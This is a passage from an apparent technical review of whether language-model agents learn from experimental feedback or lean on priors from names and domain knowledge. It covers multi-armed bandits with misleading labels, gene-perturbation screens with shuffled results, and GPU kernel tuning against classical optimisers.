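| Random strings, clothing | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.15 |

Qwen nearly matched UCB1 when the names were random strings, so it was able to explore. With helpful ranks in the plain bandit task, it tried only one arm in each of its ten runs and got a perfect score. With misleading ranks, it still tried only 1.7 arms on average and scored 0.79. The perfect score therefore doesn't show that Qwen learned anything from the rewards. Most tests of model agents use sensible names, and Austin and colleagues point out that such tests mix learning from rewards with guessing from names in unknown proportions.

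OLMo's score of 1.00 means it chose the worst garment in every round of every run. But OLMo hardly explored in the clothing task, whatever the arms were called. With random strings as names, it tried an average of 1.2 of the three arms and scored 0.47, about what a player would get by picking one arm at random and never switching. The misleading names mostly determined which arm it stayed on.

The rank labels are also a questionable test of a prior. A model that reads "Highest Reward" in its instructions can reasonably treat the label as information from the user, even though it is false. The domain terms are a better test, because the expectation that flannel suits cold weather comes from training. These terms misled all three models badly in the clothing task, but in the farm task they did not affect Gemini and affected Qwen only mildly.

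### An episode that never reaches the best arm

The mistake persists in one of Gemini's runs, in which a customer who lives in a cold climate wants a shirt. The flannel shirt gives a reward of 25, the midweight t-shirt 50 and the tank top 75, but Gemini isn't told these values.

1. In its first six choices, the model picks the flannel shirt twice and the t-shirt four times. It sees averages of 25 and 50.
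2. Before the seventh choice, it notes that the t-shirt has done best and that the flannel shirt has underperformed. It calls the untried tank top "objectively the worst choice" for the cold and a poor candidate for exploration. It picks the t-shirt again.
3. Before the eighth, it reasons that two tries are few and that flannel ought to suit the weather, so the shirt's true average may be higher. It picks the flannel shirt and gets 25.
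4. Before the ninth, it considers testing the tank top, decides that a high reward is very unlikely in the cold, and returns to the t-shirt.

By this point the model has missed 300 points, whereas it would have missed only 75 by trying each garment once. It has still read every average correctly. Its expectations about clothing affected only which garments it tried. It tried the flannel shirt a third time after two poor results and never tried the tank top. The third try is partly defensible, because the prompt showed only averages and counts, so the model couldn't see that the flannel shirt had returned exactly 25 points each time.

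Whether the flannel shirt's poor results favour the tank top depends on how the model's beliefs about the two are connected. Suppose it believes that flannel beats a tank top by 30 points in cold weather, however generous the customers are overall. A reward of 25 for flannel then implies −5 for the tank top, and more flannel results can't change the 30-point gap. If the model had instead held separate expectations of 70 for flannel and 40 for the tank top, and these were the only two options, a few rewards of 25 for flannel would have made it switch to the tank top.

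*Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) states the general condition. Someone who always picks the arm that currently looks best will never switch to a second arm if the first arm's rewards carry no information about the difference between the two. They can follow Bayes' rule perfectly and stay wrong forever. They keep their prior, but this isn't entrenchment as defined earlier, because they never see the evidence that would warrant a change.

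Deliberate exploration can break the deadlock, since a good discovery pays off in every remaining round. Suppose the t-shirt reliably pays 50, the tank top pays either 75 or 25, and $m$ rounds remain. If $p$ is the probability that the tank top pays 75, trying it gains $25m$ points with probability $p$ and loses 25 points otherwise. It is worthwhile if

$$25\,p\,m > 25\,(1-p), \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{1}{m+1}.$$

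With eight rounds left, an 11% chance is enough to justify a test. By Gemini's seventh choice, with four rounds left, the threshold had risen to 20%. High confidence about tank tops in the cold could justify the later refusals to test, but in the early rounds even modest doubt was reason enough to try.

### Why negative rewards trigger exploration

Subtracting 100 from every reward turns 75, 50 and 25 into −25, −50 and −75. The gaps between the arms stay the same, so the change shouldn't affect a player's choices. Austin and colleagues found that the subtraction made the models explore far more. With misleading ranks in the plain bandit task, Qwen's regret fell from 0.79 to 0.17, and in the clothing task OLMo's fell from 1.00 to 0.38. Gemini's regret with misleading garments fell from 0.56 to 0.27. With helpful ranks, the extra exploration was unnecessary, and Qwen's regret rose from 0.00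 to 0.15.

To separate the effect of a reward's sign from that of its size, the researchers made the model choose the arm with the most promising name first, set that arm's reward to values from −2 to 2, and recorded how often the model switched on its next turn. Qwen and OLMo switched much more often when the reward was negative. Gemini did so only in the clothing setting. The size of the reward had no consistent effect in this test. In the main task, however, dividing all rewards by 100 lowered Qwen's regret with misleading ranks from 0.90 to 0.35 in the clothing setting.

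Models probably behave this way because they have a prior about numbers as well as names. In most text, a positive score means success and a negative one means failure. If a model expects an untried arm to give a reward of roughly zero, a reward of −25 makes the untried arms look better than the one it has tried, while a reward of 25 makes them look worse. The results fit this explanation, but the researchers didn't measure what the models expected from untried arms. If the explanation is right, an agent might explore more when a laboratory reports shortfalls from a target instead of the yields themselves.

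### Warnings and instructions to explore

Austin and colleagues also added a warning that names might be misleading and not match the rewards. In another version, they added an instruction to explore after the warning. The table shows normalised regret with misleading names.

| Model, names and setting | Original prompt | Warning | Warning and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ranks, plain bandit | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
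| OLMo, ranks, clothing | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| OLMo, domain terms, clothing | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Gemini, domain terms, clothing | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Qwen, domain terms, farm | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

The warning alone was unreliable, and it was associated with higher regret for Qwen in the farm task. Adding the instruction led the models to try nearly all the arms in most conditions. Gemini, for which the warning alone had been enough, did slightly worse in the clothing task with the instruction added. Both additions usually raised regret when names were helpful. For example, with the warning and the instruction together, Qwen's regret with helpful ranks in the plain bandit task rose from 0.00 to 0.17.

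These results also hint that the models could give up their prior once they had evidence against it. After the instruction, Qwen tried all three arms in every plain bandit run with misleading ranks. Its regret averaged 122.5 points, 75 of which necessarily came from trying each arm once. It must therefore have spent most of the remaining rounds on the best arm, even though that arm was called "Lowest Reward". The instruction's warning may have already weakened its reliance on the names, but the main obstacle still seems to have been collecting the evidence. This agrees with the gap that Guiomar and colleagues found between sampling and interpretation.

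### Noise, reasoning and model size

Adding random noise to the rewards changed little. With misleading ranks in the plain bandit task, Qwen's regret was 0.79 without noise and 0.87 at the highest noise level, where the noise had a standard deviation of 12.5. Even that level is fairly mild, because trying two neighbouring arms once each would rank them correctly about 92% of the time, given that their averages differ by 25. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a single result gives almost no information, as can happen in biology.

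The effect of longer reasoning is unclear because the researchers never tested the same model with and without it. They limited Qwen and OLMo to 150 tokens of thinking and set no limit for Gemini. Gemini's better results might come from the extra thinking or from other differences between the models. Unlimited thinking did not prevent the tank-top episode, in which the model repeatedly considered exploring and then reasoned against it.

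Among the Qwen models, the 14-billion-parameter version was the most resistant to misleading ranks in the plain bandit task. It scored 0.49, compared with 0.79 for the 32-billion version and 0.95 for the 8-billion version, which barely explored even with random strings. With ten runs per condition, these differences may be partly chance. For what appears to be a single condition, Qwen with helpful sentiment words in the plain bandit task, the reported score is 0.09 in one set of runs and 0.27 in another.

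### How far the results carry over

All three main models are small or inexpensive, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the most capable of them, was also the least affected. Stronger models may be even less affected by misleading names in a task this easy. But Gemini's advantage shrank when the task had five arms. With misleading ranks in the plain bandit version, its regret rose from 0.27 to 0.60, and it tried fewer than three of the five arms on average. Some increase is unavoidable, since trying five evenly spaced arms once each would produce a regret of 0.25. Real experiments can offer thousands of options, too many to try each one.

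The summary of averages in the prompt probably made the task easier than most real ones. When Qwen received the raw list of choices and rewards instead, its regret with misleading farm names rose from 0.28 to 0.82. Even with random strings as farm names, it rose from 0.15 to 0.38. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also needed a summary for their one successful prompt. Software can compute averages for three arms, but averages help little when an agent tests each candidate only once.

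The experimenters deliberately gave the most promising name to the worst option, but names are right more often than that in practice. Suppose a task has either fully helpful or fully swapped names. With ranks in the plain bandit task, Qwen scored 0.00 when the names were helpful and 0.79 when they were swapped, which beats UCB1's 0.15 on average if names are helpful more than 81% of the time. For Gemini with garments, the threshold is 84%. The threshold rises in longer tasks, because UCB1 loses reward to exploration only once, while a stuck model loses reward in every round. Over 100 rounds, trying each arm once would add only 0.015 to UCB1's score. If Qwen stayed as stuck as it was over ten rounds, the names would have to be helpful 98% of the time for it to match UCB1.

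## Choosing genes to test when the results are shuffled

Gene names usually help a language model trained on the biology literature, which describes which genes take part in which processes, so the model can make good guesses before any experiment. Researchers disagree about whether experimental results improve its later guesses.

### Searching for hits in batches

In a gene-perturbation screen, biologists switch genes off or turn them up, typically one gene per cell, and measure the effect on, for example, the release of an immune signal. They call a gene that produces the desired effect a *hit*. Humans have about 19,000 protein-coding genes, and a screen may contain from a handful to a few thousand hits. Because testing every gene is expensive, a laboratory can test a small batch, study the results and then choose the next batch.

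*BioDiscoveryAgent* (Roohani, Lee and colleagues, 2024) has a language model choose which genes to test. In each round, the prompt describes the experiment and lists the results so far, and the model writes a reflection, a research plan and a list of genes to test next. It can name any gene, and it receives a summary of the remaining ones only if it keeps proposing invalid or repeated names. The results come from completed screens rather than new experiments. Over five rounds of 128 genes, the agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the best classical baseline for each of six screens by an average of 21%.

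The lead was especially large in the early rounds, when prior knowledge matters most. Roohani and colleagues tested whether the results mattered too by running 30 rounds of 32 genes on a screen for interferon-gamma (IFNG), an immune signal. The agent did best when it knew the goal and saw the results. An agent that saw only the results started badly but eventually overtook one that knew only the goal. This suggests the model was learning from its experiments.

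### True and permuted results

In September 2025, Rushil Gupta, Jason Hartford and Bang Liu (a different Gupta from the one in the coin-flip study) tested the same agent with shuffled, or permuted, feedback. They used five screens of more than 18,000 genes each, returned to five rounds of 128 genes, and shuffled both the measurements and the hit labels.

The table gives the average number of hits over five runs. Its first row gives the number expected from random choice. An agent that picks 640 of 18,000 genes at random should find about 3.6% of the hits, or about 23 of the 654 in the IL2 screen.

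| Model and feedback | IL2 | IFNG | Carnevale | Sanchez | Sanchez Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 23 | 33 | 34 | 33 | 33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, true | 39.4 | 44 | 32.4 | 23.2 | 43.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, permuted | 37 | 51 | 31.6 | 30.8 | 45 |
| Qwen-2-7B, true | 33.2 | 26.2 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 26 |
| Qwen-2-7B, permuted | 29 | 32.4 | 29 | 24.2 | 35.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, true | 59.4 | 78.8 | 43.8 | 31.6 | 51.8 |
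| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, permuted | 57.6 | 79.4 | 42 | 33.8 | 57.6 |

Across the five screens, Claude found 265 hits with true feedback and 270 with shuffled feedback, compared with about 155 expected by chance. Its prior knowledge evidently helped it choose genes, but there is no sign that true feedback improved its choices. Gupta and colleagues conclude that language models trained in the usual way do not use feedback to design experiments.

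The small models are weaker evidence for that conclusion. With true feedback, Qwen fell below chance on four of the five screens, and Llama fell well below it on Sanchez. When a model does no better than chance with true feedback, shuffling the results has no advantage to remove. These models did fail to learn, but they may have been too weak to choose genes sensibly whatever the prompt contained.

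The test could also miss a small benefit. The number of hits in a random draw of 640 genes has a standard deviation of about 5. If the agent's runs vary by a similar amount, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of $5\sqrt{2/5}$, or about 3, so a single screen could miss a benefit of six hits. Pooling the five screens reduces the standard error to about 1.4 hits per screen. Claude averaged one fewer hit per screen with true feedback than with shuffled feedback, which makes a benefit of more than about two hits unlikely for this model and procedure.

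### How much was there to learn?

A hit helps an agent find more hits only if it makes other genes more likely to be hits. Qwen found about 26 hits per screen, so it knew of roughly 21 before the last round. Suppose each of those led it to ten untested related genes. If 7% of these genes were hits instead of the usual 5%, testing all 210 would yield only four extra hits, too few for the experiment to detect on one screen. If 15% were hits, testing them would yield 21 extra hits.

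Linear UCB, a classical method, fits a linear relationship between a numerical description of each gene and its outcome, then chooses genes with the upper-confidence-bound rule. Gupta and colleagues used Qwen's embeddings, the model's internal numerical representations of the genes, as the descriptions. The method found 93 hits on the IL2 screen, while the Qwen agent found 33.2. The IL2 screen therefore contained plenty to learn, and Qwen's embeddings held useful information that the agent didn't use in its proposals. The same method found only 31 hits on each of the Carnevale and Sanchez screens, slightly below chance, so the agent's failure there is less surprising.

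The paper's results only partly support its broader claim that classical methods consistently beat language model agents. The other classical method, a Gaussian process, found 147.8 hits on IL2 but only 23 on IFNG, and lost to the Llama agent on three screens. (Its scores are identical for Llama's and Qwen's embeddings, so it may have used one set for both.) On Sanchez Down, the Llama agent narrowly beat both classical methods. A later comparison, in which the agent could also search for similar genes, supports the claim better. Linear UCB beat every version of the agent, including one running on Claude 4 Sonnet, on all five screens.

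### Letting software fill the batch

Gupta and colleagues also propose a hybrid called LLMNN, which gives the model less to do. In each round the model names five genes as centres. Software then finds the untested genes nearest to each centre in an embedding space and fills the batch with about 26 genes per centre. The results go into the next prompt, and the software keeps track of which genes it has already used.

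With Claude 4 Sonnet, the better version of LLMNN found 179.4 hits on IL2, while the ordinary agent with gene search found 65.2. LLMNN beat that agent on four of the five screens, but Linear UCB beat LLMNN on three. Asking Claude to write out its reflections and plan lowered LLMNN's score on every screen, while asking Llama to do so raised its score on every screen.

Replacing Claude's centres with random ones reduced the IL2 score to 76, so the model's choices mattered. But this change removed both the model's prior and its response to feedback. LLMNN could therefore succeed because the model picks good starting points and the software searches around them, even if the model learns little from feedback.

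### A newer model that gains from results

Wainrib and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in March 2026. They used data from Cell Painting, a method that stains cells with six fluorescent dyes and measures thousands of features of the images. Each task was to find gene knockouts that change one feature, such as the brightness of a stain in the nucleus. The agent chose ten batches of 100 genes from about 8,000. Each condition covered ten target features, with ten runs per feature.

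The prompt listed every untested gene. Agents with feedback also saw the label and p-value of every tested gene, and the five most common prefixes among the names of the hits. Related genes often share a prefix, so these prefixes were a strong hint about which families to try. A more elaborate version also showed the model side effects on other features and had it revise a written list of hypotheses after each round.

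| Method | Average hits |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 11.0 |
| Gaussian process | 19.5 |
| Sonnet 4.5, no feedback | 20.1 |
| Sonnet 4.5, true feedback | 21.8 |
| Sonnet 4.6, no feedback | 20.4 |
| Sonnet 4.6, permuted feedback | 18.4 |
| Sonnet 4.6, true feedback | 29.3 |
| Sonnet 4.6, true feedback with side effects and hypotheses | 31.4 |

Sonnet 4.6 found 8.9 more hits with true results than with none, and it improved on all ten features. It found 10.9 more hits with true results than with shuffled ones, so most of that gap comes from the benefit of true results. The other two hits are the apparent harm from shuffled results, which is too small on average to distinguish from chance. On the three features with the fewest hits to find, though, the agent found 26 to 41% fewer hits with shuffled results than with none, and two of those differences are statistically clear. This suggests that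 the agent was using the results it was given.

The gain varied widely between features. Hits rose from 17.0 to 43.1 on one, but only from 12.8 to 14.3 on another. Wainrib and colleagues attribute the difference to gene families, which help only where related genes have similar effects.

In a run on the nuclear brightness feature, the agent followed up hits by testing genes from the same family. In round 6 it found a hit in a family of enzymes called KLK. Two rounds later it tested ten relatives and found three more hits. It also found one hit among five UBE2 genes in round 7, then tested 23 others in later rounds and found no more. The final batch of 19 was still a reasonable choice, because one of the nine UBE2 genes tested before it had been a hit, well above the 2% rate for the whole set of genes.

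Software counted the prefixes, so some of the inference happened outside the model. The permuted condition confirms that correct labels matter to the system as a whole, but it doesn't show that Sonnet 4.6 would have found the same patterns in a plain list of results.

### Why the older model gained so little

With feedback, 45% of the genes that Sonnet 4.5 proposed were not available, compared with 9% for Sonnet 4.6. Most of Sonnet 4.5's unavailable genes were real and came from sensible families. The software replaced them with random choices. Their share of proposals rose from zero in round 1 to about 60% by round 6, as the model increasingly named genes from memory instead of using the list.

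A rough calculation separates each model's own picks from the random ones. If 45% of Sonnet 4.5's 1,000 tests were random, they would have produced about five hits, leaving 17 hits from the 550 tests it chose, or 3.1%. The same calculation for Sonnet 4.6 gives 28 hits from 910 tests, also 3.1%. The comparison favors Sonnet 4.5, because an agent that makes fewer picks can stop before its good candidates run out. Even so, Sonnet 4.5 may have learned from its results but lost the benefit by naming genes it couldn't test. Wainrib and colleagues caution that the two models also differ in other ways, including biological knowledge and handling of long prompts.

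The model's proposals still reflected its domain prior because it didn't follow the list, which is a different failure from holding an unyielding belief about biology. Total hits can't be used to distinguish the two failures.

### Smaller gains across more models

*Biology-in-the-loop*, from September 2026, compares several model families on 20 screens, again in ten rounds of 100 genes. It measures success with an *enrichment factor*:

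$$\text{enrichment} = \frac{\text{hits found}}{\text{tests counted} \times \text{hit rate of the whole screen}}.$$

In a screen where 1% of the genes are hits, 1,000 random tests should find ten hits, so an agent that finds 47 has an enrichment of 4.7. Invented gene names and unfilled places count as tests, but real genes that the original screen did not measure do not.

In the control condition, the prompt still listed the genes already tested but left out their results. Random choice gives an enrichment of 1, so the model's advantage in each condition is its enrichment minus 1. The last column below shows what share of that advantage remained without results.

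| Model | With results | Without results | Advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.71 | 4.38 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.86 | 3.55 | 89% |
| GLM-5.1 | 4.00 | 3.65 | 88% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.00 | 2.72 | 86% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2.65 | 2.32 | 80% |

All five models did better with results, but most of their advantage came from the prior. On the same scale, Sonnet 4.6 kept 51% of its advantage in the Cell Painting experiment when it received no feedback, and Sonnet 4.5 kept 84%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better with permuted feedback, at about 105% of its advantage.

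The scores may understate what some models learned. With results in the prompt, 54% of Kimi's picks were missing or outside the screen's set of genes, compared with 37% without results. Kimi still found more hits with results, even though fewer of its picks were usable.

The choice of screens probably biased the results in the other direction. A screen was eligible only if the best language model already showed some ability to predict hits from the description. This favours priors, and feedback could help more on screens where the prior is poor.

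### A small model trained to use results

The same study introduces AssayFormer, a model with about 4 million parameters trained on 1,349 past screens. During part of its training, it was rewarded only for finding more hits than a frozen copy of itself that was given no results. On its own it reached an enrichment of 4.83, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 4.81, but it reached that score differently, starting slowly and improving as results came in. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, started well and then levelled off.

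In one screen for genes that affect an inflammation pathway, AssayFormer had received results for 300 genes, including 24 hits. The next batch it chose contained 11 hits. When the researchers withheld the results, the batch it chose at the same point contained 7 hits.

AssayFormer's weights are also frozen during a screen, so frozen weights alone can't explain why language models gain less. Training matters, but so does what AssayFormer learned from past screens about which genes tend to be hits together.

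*Biology-in-the-loop* reports the best results from having a language model choose the first three batches and AssayFormer the remaining seven. This raised enrichment to 5.67 with either Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.6 Sol. LLMNN divides the work similarly but scored only 2.39 on these screens, and the hypothesis-keeping agent from the Cell Painting study scored 2.76. Both scores depend on the underlying language model as well as the method.

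Training a language model on past screens also helped, raising Qwen3.6-27B from 2.65 to 3.69. Some of this improvement may come from a better prior about which genes are often hits, rather than from better use of feedback. The share of its hits that were common essential genes, which most cells need to survive and which turn up in many screens, rose from 31% to 38%.

### What could explain the disagreement

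Model strength partly explains the difference. Gupta and colleagues ran their permutation test on two small open models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all much older than the models that later showed gains. But strength doesn't predict the size of the gain. In the five-model comparison, experimental results raised every model's enrichment by 0.28 to 0.35, and Qwen, the weakest, gained about as much as Gemini.

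The biology of the screens can't fully explain why the findings differ either. Three of the five screens in the permutation test came from two publications that also supplied five of the 20 screens in *Biology-in-the-loop*. Roohani and colleagues found that seeing results helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the IFNG screen, but permuting the results later made no difference for the same model and screen.

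Those two experiments differed in their number of rounds and in their controls. With five rounds of 128 genes, the agent chooses a fifth of its tests before seeing any results and can respond to feedback only four times. With 30 rounds of 32, it chooses about 3% of its tests before seeing any results and can respond 29 times. One control withheld results, and the other scrambled them.

The prompts probably matter as much. Wainrib and colleagues told their agent to look for relatives of successful genes, supplied the prefixes and listed every gene it could still test. With that list, a model can pick out the remaining members of a gene family without remembering which are available. The example prompt in *Biology-in-the-loop* instead has the model return only a list of genes and includes the instruction "Use only your knowledge of biology". A model that followed that instruction literally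 would give the results too little weight.

The number of candidates also affects how much an agent can gain, because an agent that can test a larger share of them has more opportunity to follow up each hit. In the Cell Painting experiment, 1,000 tests covered about an eighth of the available genes. The same number covered about 5% in the 20-screen comparison, and the 640 tests in the permutation experiment covered less than 4%.

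All of these comparisons count hits. Comparing the next batch directly, as Chan and Mora Jimenez did for training settings, is more sensitive. Running one current model on the same screens with both kinds of prompt would show how much of the disagreement comes from the instructions.

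## Writing GPU code under repeated measurement

Code gives an agent richer results than a gene screen, which returns little more than a label for each gene. A computer can compile a program, check its output and time it within minutes. Redko and colleagues studied both static prompts and iterative feedback on code for graphics processors (GPUs). They conclude that feedback helps when a model knows the programming language well and can do harm when it doesn't, but several of their results have simpler explanations.

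### Kernels, tiles and schedules

A *GPU kernel* is a small program that runs on a graphics processor, where thousands of threads carry out the same instructions on different data. The programmer divides the threads into blocks of at most 1,024. For matrix multiplication, the programmer also chooses a *tile size*, the dimensions of the rectangular part of the result that each block computes. Each block copies the numbers it needs, piece by piece, into a small, fast memory that its threads share.

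The tile size determines how often the GPU has to fetch the same number from slower memory. Suppose a kernel multiplies an $M \times K$ matrix by a $K \times N$ matrix using square tiles of side $t$. Each tile needs $t$ rows of the first matrix and $t$ columns of the second, or $2tK$ numbers, and there are $MN/t^2$ tiles. The total is

$$\frac{MN}{t^2} \times 2tK = \frac{2MNK}{t}.$$

Doubling $t$ halves the traffic. But larger tiles use more of the fast memory, and with small matrices they leave too few blocks to keep the whole GPU busy. The best tile size therefore depends on the input.

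Most programmers write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's extension of C++. The less common alternative in this experiment is TVM IR, also called TensorIR. *How to Train Your Little Dragon* (2026) describes it as the loop-level representation inside Apache TVM, an open-source compiler for deep learning. A TVM program can start as plain loops that are correct but slow. A *schedule* then specifies transformations such as tiling the loops and mapping them onto GPU threads.

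TVM's own classical tuner, MetaSchedule, searches for fast schedules. *Tensor Program Optimization with Probabilistic Programs* (2022) describes how it builds them from steps such as splitting a loop or sampling tile sizes that divide the loop evenly. A statistical model predicts which variants will be fast, MetaSchedule runs a selection of them on the hardware, and the measured times update the model.

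### The same settings at every input size

In the static test, Redko and colleagues asked gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Coder-Next to write CUDA kernels for matrix multiplication, a convolution fused with other steps, and softmax (which turns a row of numbers into probabilities), each at ten input sizes. The reference code in the prompt always contained the input size. In one version of the prompt, the researchers also repeated the size at the end and told the model to optimise mainly for it.

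The models repeatedly used the same few settings. About 80% of the convolution kernels and 40% of the softmax kernels used 256 threads per block. For matrix multiplication, the paper reports that three values cover up to 78% of the kernels. In its detailed table, however, each of the three tile dimensions equals 32 in only about 27% of generations. Those shares add up to roughly 80%, so the 78% figure may be a sum over the three dimensions.

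The reminder at the end of the prompt had no measurable effect. Both versions of the prompt gave the input size, so this comparison tests only the reminder. The most frequently chosen settings stayed the same as the input size changed, which is better evidence of default bias.

To measure how much the defaults slowed the code, the researchers kept each algorithm fixed and tried other settings by hand. The table shows some of the results. The slowdown is the runtime with the default setting divided by the best runtime.

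| Operation and input size | Fastest setting | Models' usual setting | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, 32 × 512 | 64 threads | 256 threads | 1.01 |
| Softmax, 1,024 × 16,384 | 1,024 threads | 256 threads | 1.76 |
| Matrix multiplication, 32 × 32 × 32 | tile 16/8/64 | tile 32/32/32 | 1.03 |
| Matrix multiplication, 1,024 × 1,024 × 1,024 | tile 32/64/16 | tile 32/32/32 | 1.66 |
| Matrix multiplication, 4,096 × 4,096 × 4,096 | tile 64/64/64 | tile 32/32/32 | 1.67 |
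| Fused convolution, largest input | 512 threads | 256 threads | 1.01 |

The usual settings barely slowed the kernels on small inputs but slowed them a great deal on some large ones. In the largest multiplication, tiles of 64 halve the memory traffic by the formula above, and the kernel took 16.1 milliseconds instead of 26.9. How often a model repeats a setting is a poor guide to how much that setting slows the kernel. The convolution kernel had by far the strongest default, yet the default never slowed it by more than 3%.

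### Fifty trials with fixed code

A further experiment tested whether a model finds better settings when it can keep trying. Redko and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b working CUDA code for nine matrix multiplication tasks and nine softmax tasks and let it change only the thread and tile settings. The model and Optuna-TPE, a classical optimiser, each had 50 trials per task.

Optuna found the faster kernel on 14 of the 18 tasks. On average, the model's best kernel took about 8% longer to run than Optuna's for matrix multiplication and 23% longer for softmax. The code always worked, so invalid programs can't explain the difference.

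The model searched a much narrower range than Optuna. For softmax, 84% of its thread counts fell in the lowest band of the researchers' histogram, compared with 14% of Optuna's. For matrix multiplication, it never tried a value above 132 for the first tile dimension. This could reflect a domain prior in favour of small values, or a tendency to stay near whatever had worked best so far. Starting the model with a good result at the high end of the range would help distinguish these explanations.

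### Five rounds of feedback

In the main iterative experiment, the model wrote the code itself. Software compiled and tested each kernel. Another call to the model then diagnosed any failure or, if the kernel worked, suggested a way to speed it up. The model tried again with this advice, for up to five rounds.

The 200 tasks came from two difficulty levels of KernelBench, a standard benchmark. The researchers ran each task at its original size and at a much smaller one. One softmax task, for example, shrank from 4,096 rows of 393,216 numbers to 4 rows of 384. The models used were gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Coder-Next and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

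Across 12 comparisons, covering three models, two difficulty levels and two size ranges, the share of kernels that compiled and gave correct results rose from the first round to the fifth in 11 cases for CUDA but fell in all 12 for TVM IR. Redko and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' weaker prior for TVM IR. They say an error message shows that an attempt failed but doesn't supply the patterns a model needs to write a valid and efficient schedule.

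These shares describe the latest attempt in each round. The share of tasks with at least one working kernel so far cannot fall, and a sensible user would keep the last version that worked. Feedback also led to improvements in TVM IR, where some kernels got faster while others broke. The gains over the first attempt were larger than in CUDA, which the researchers attribute to CUDA kernels having less room to improve.

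The researchers also had the model write five kernels independently, then a sixth after seeing feedback on all five. Working in sequence generally produced more improvements for a similar number of model calls, except on full-size CUDA tasks, where the two approaches did about equally well.

### How feedback can break working code

Kernels that pass their tests can break later because the model keeps changing them to make them faster. For example, a TVM loop with 8,192 independent steps runs correctly one step at a time. It fails after the obvious-looking optimisation of giving each step its own thread in a single block, because a block can have at most 1,024 threads. *CuTeGen* (2026), another system for writing GPU kernels, goes back to debugging whenever an optimisation introduces an error.

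A simple model shows how this affects the share of working code. Suppose that in each round a fraction $b$ of the working kernels break and the model repairs a fraction $r$ of the broken ones. If $p$ is the share that works now, the share in the next round is

$$p' = (1-b)\,p + r\,(1-p).$$

Over many rounds, the share of working kernels approaches $r/(r+b)$. With invented rates of $r = 30\%$ and $b = 20\%$, the limit is 60%. If 80% of the kernels work in the first round, the share falls to 70, 65, 63 and 61% over the next four rounds. If only 40% work in the first round, it rises to 50, 55, 58 and 59%.

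The model may respond to feedback equally well in TVM IR and CUDA, with only the starting point differing. The TVM agent had a considerable head start because it began with a correct TVM program and had to make it faster, while the CUDA agent had to translate PyTorch code into a new kernel. In the first round, TVM IR had a higher share of working kernels than CUDA in 9 of the 12 comparisons. In the other three, its share started no higher than CUDA's and still fell, so a head start can't be the whole explanation.

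The instructions may also have increased the breakage, because they required the TVM agent to change the code in every round, even if no safe improvement remained.

Feedback can also increase the number of working kernels while their average speed falls. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBenchX*, followed an agent that writes kernels in Triton, a Python-based language for GPUs. Over three rounds, the share of correct kernels rose from 18.2% to 30.7%, but their average speedup over ordinary PyTorch fell from 1.58× to 1.44×.

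The average covers only correct kernels, so much of this drop comes from slow kernels that were added once they were repaired. After the first round of repairs, the newly correct kernels had an average speedup of 1.16, compared with 1.58 for those that had already worked. One repaired kernel took about 13 times as long as PyTorch. Wang and colleagues point out that an error message identifies a local fault, but making a kernel faster may require a different overall design, which the feedback doesn't show.

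### A classical tuner on small inputs

At the original input sizes, the TVM agent and MetaSchedule were roughly even. At the small sizes, MetaSchedule produced the faster kernel in 65 to 71% of cases. Redko and colleagues argue that the language models kept using settings suited to standard sizes, while MetaSchedule had no prior preference for those settings and could search freely.

Their own runtime measurements give limited support for this. In the CUDA test, the usual settings slowed kernels on the smallest inputs by only 1 to 3%. The CUDA test used different kernels in a different language, so TVM defaults could still have caused larger slowdowns. But a count of wins doesn't show how large the differences were, since a kernel that is 1% slower counts as a loss.

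MetaSchedule also relies on a kind of prior knowledge, since engineers designed the transformations it can choose from, and it can try many more kernels than an agent with five rounds. *EdgeKernelBench* (2026), which uses MetaSchedule as a baseline, describes the search as repeatedly compiling and measuring candidates on the target device. Even so, kernels that language models wrote in a single attempt beat MetaSchedule's tuned kernels on some of the benchmark's tasks.

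Language models do better with TVM when they don't have to write the code. In *Reasoning Compiler*, Tang, Priebe and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, propose transformations from a list of valid ones. The prompt included the current program, its two predecessors and their predicted speeds. Software applied each transformation without changing what the program computed, and substituted a random valid one if the proposal was invalid. A tree search selected which program to develop next, using a bonus for rarely visited branches similar to UCB1.

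Across five kernels and five processors, this system reached an average speedup of 5.0 with 5.8 times fewer samples than TVM's evolutionary search. The processors were CPUs, so the result isn't directly comparable with the GPU experiment, but it suggests that a model can make useful choices in a rare representation when those choices can't break the program.

### Staying near the best result so far

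Redko and colleagues studied search without programming by asking models to minimise unknown functions. The model received only the permitted range, its earlier proposals and their losses. It had 50 trials, the same number as the optimisation algorithm CMA-ES.

The table averages the results for gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Coverage is the area of a circle around all the points tried, as a percentage of the permitted area. In five dimensions, coverage uses volume instead of area.

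| Task family | Problems | Wins, model–CMA-ES | Coverage, model | Coverage, CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic functions | 100 | 82–18 | 35% | 45% |
| Physical systems | 100 | 40–60 | 22% | 71% |
| Two-dimensional benchmarks | 48 | 26–22 | 26% | 37% |
| Five-dimensional benchmarks | 48 | 13–35 | 20% | 41% |

The models clearly won on the synthetic functions and clearly lost on the five-dimensional benchmarks. The result for physical systems is less certain, because 100 tosses of a fair coin split 40–60 or more unevenly about 6% of the time.

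The models also took much straighter paths than CMA-ES. The ratio of the distance between the first and last points to the total path length is 1 for a straight line and about 0.14 for a random walk of 50 steps. The models averaged 0.53 to 0.68 across the four families, and CMA-ES averaged 0.11 to 0.18.

In another test, the researchers evaluated ten random points and asked each model for five more. The next proposal was always closest to the best point so far, not the most recent one. In their written reasoning, the models described following a gradient, or moving in the direction that seemed to reduce the loss.

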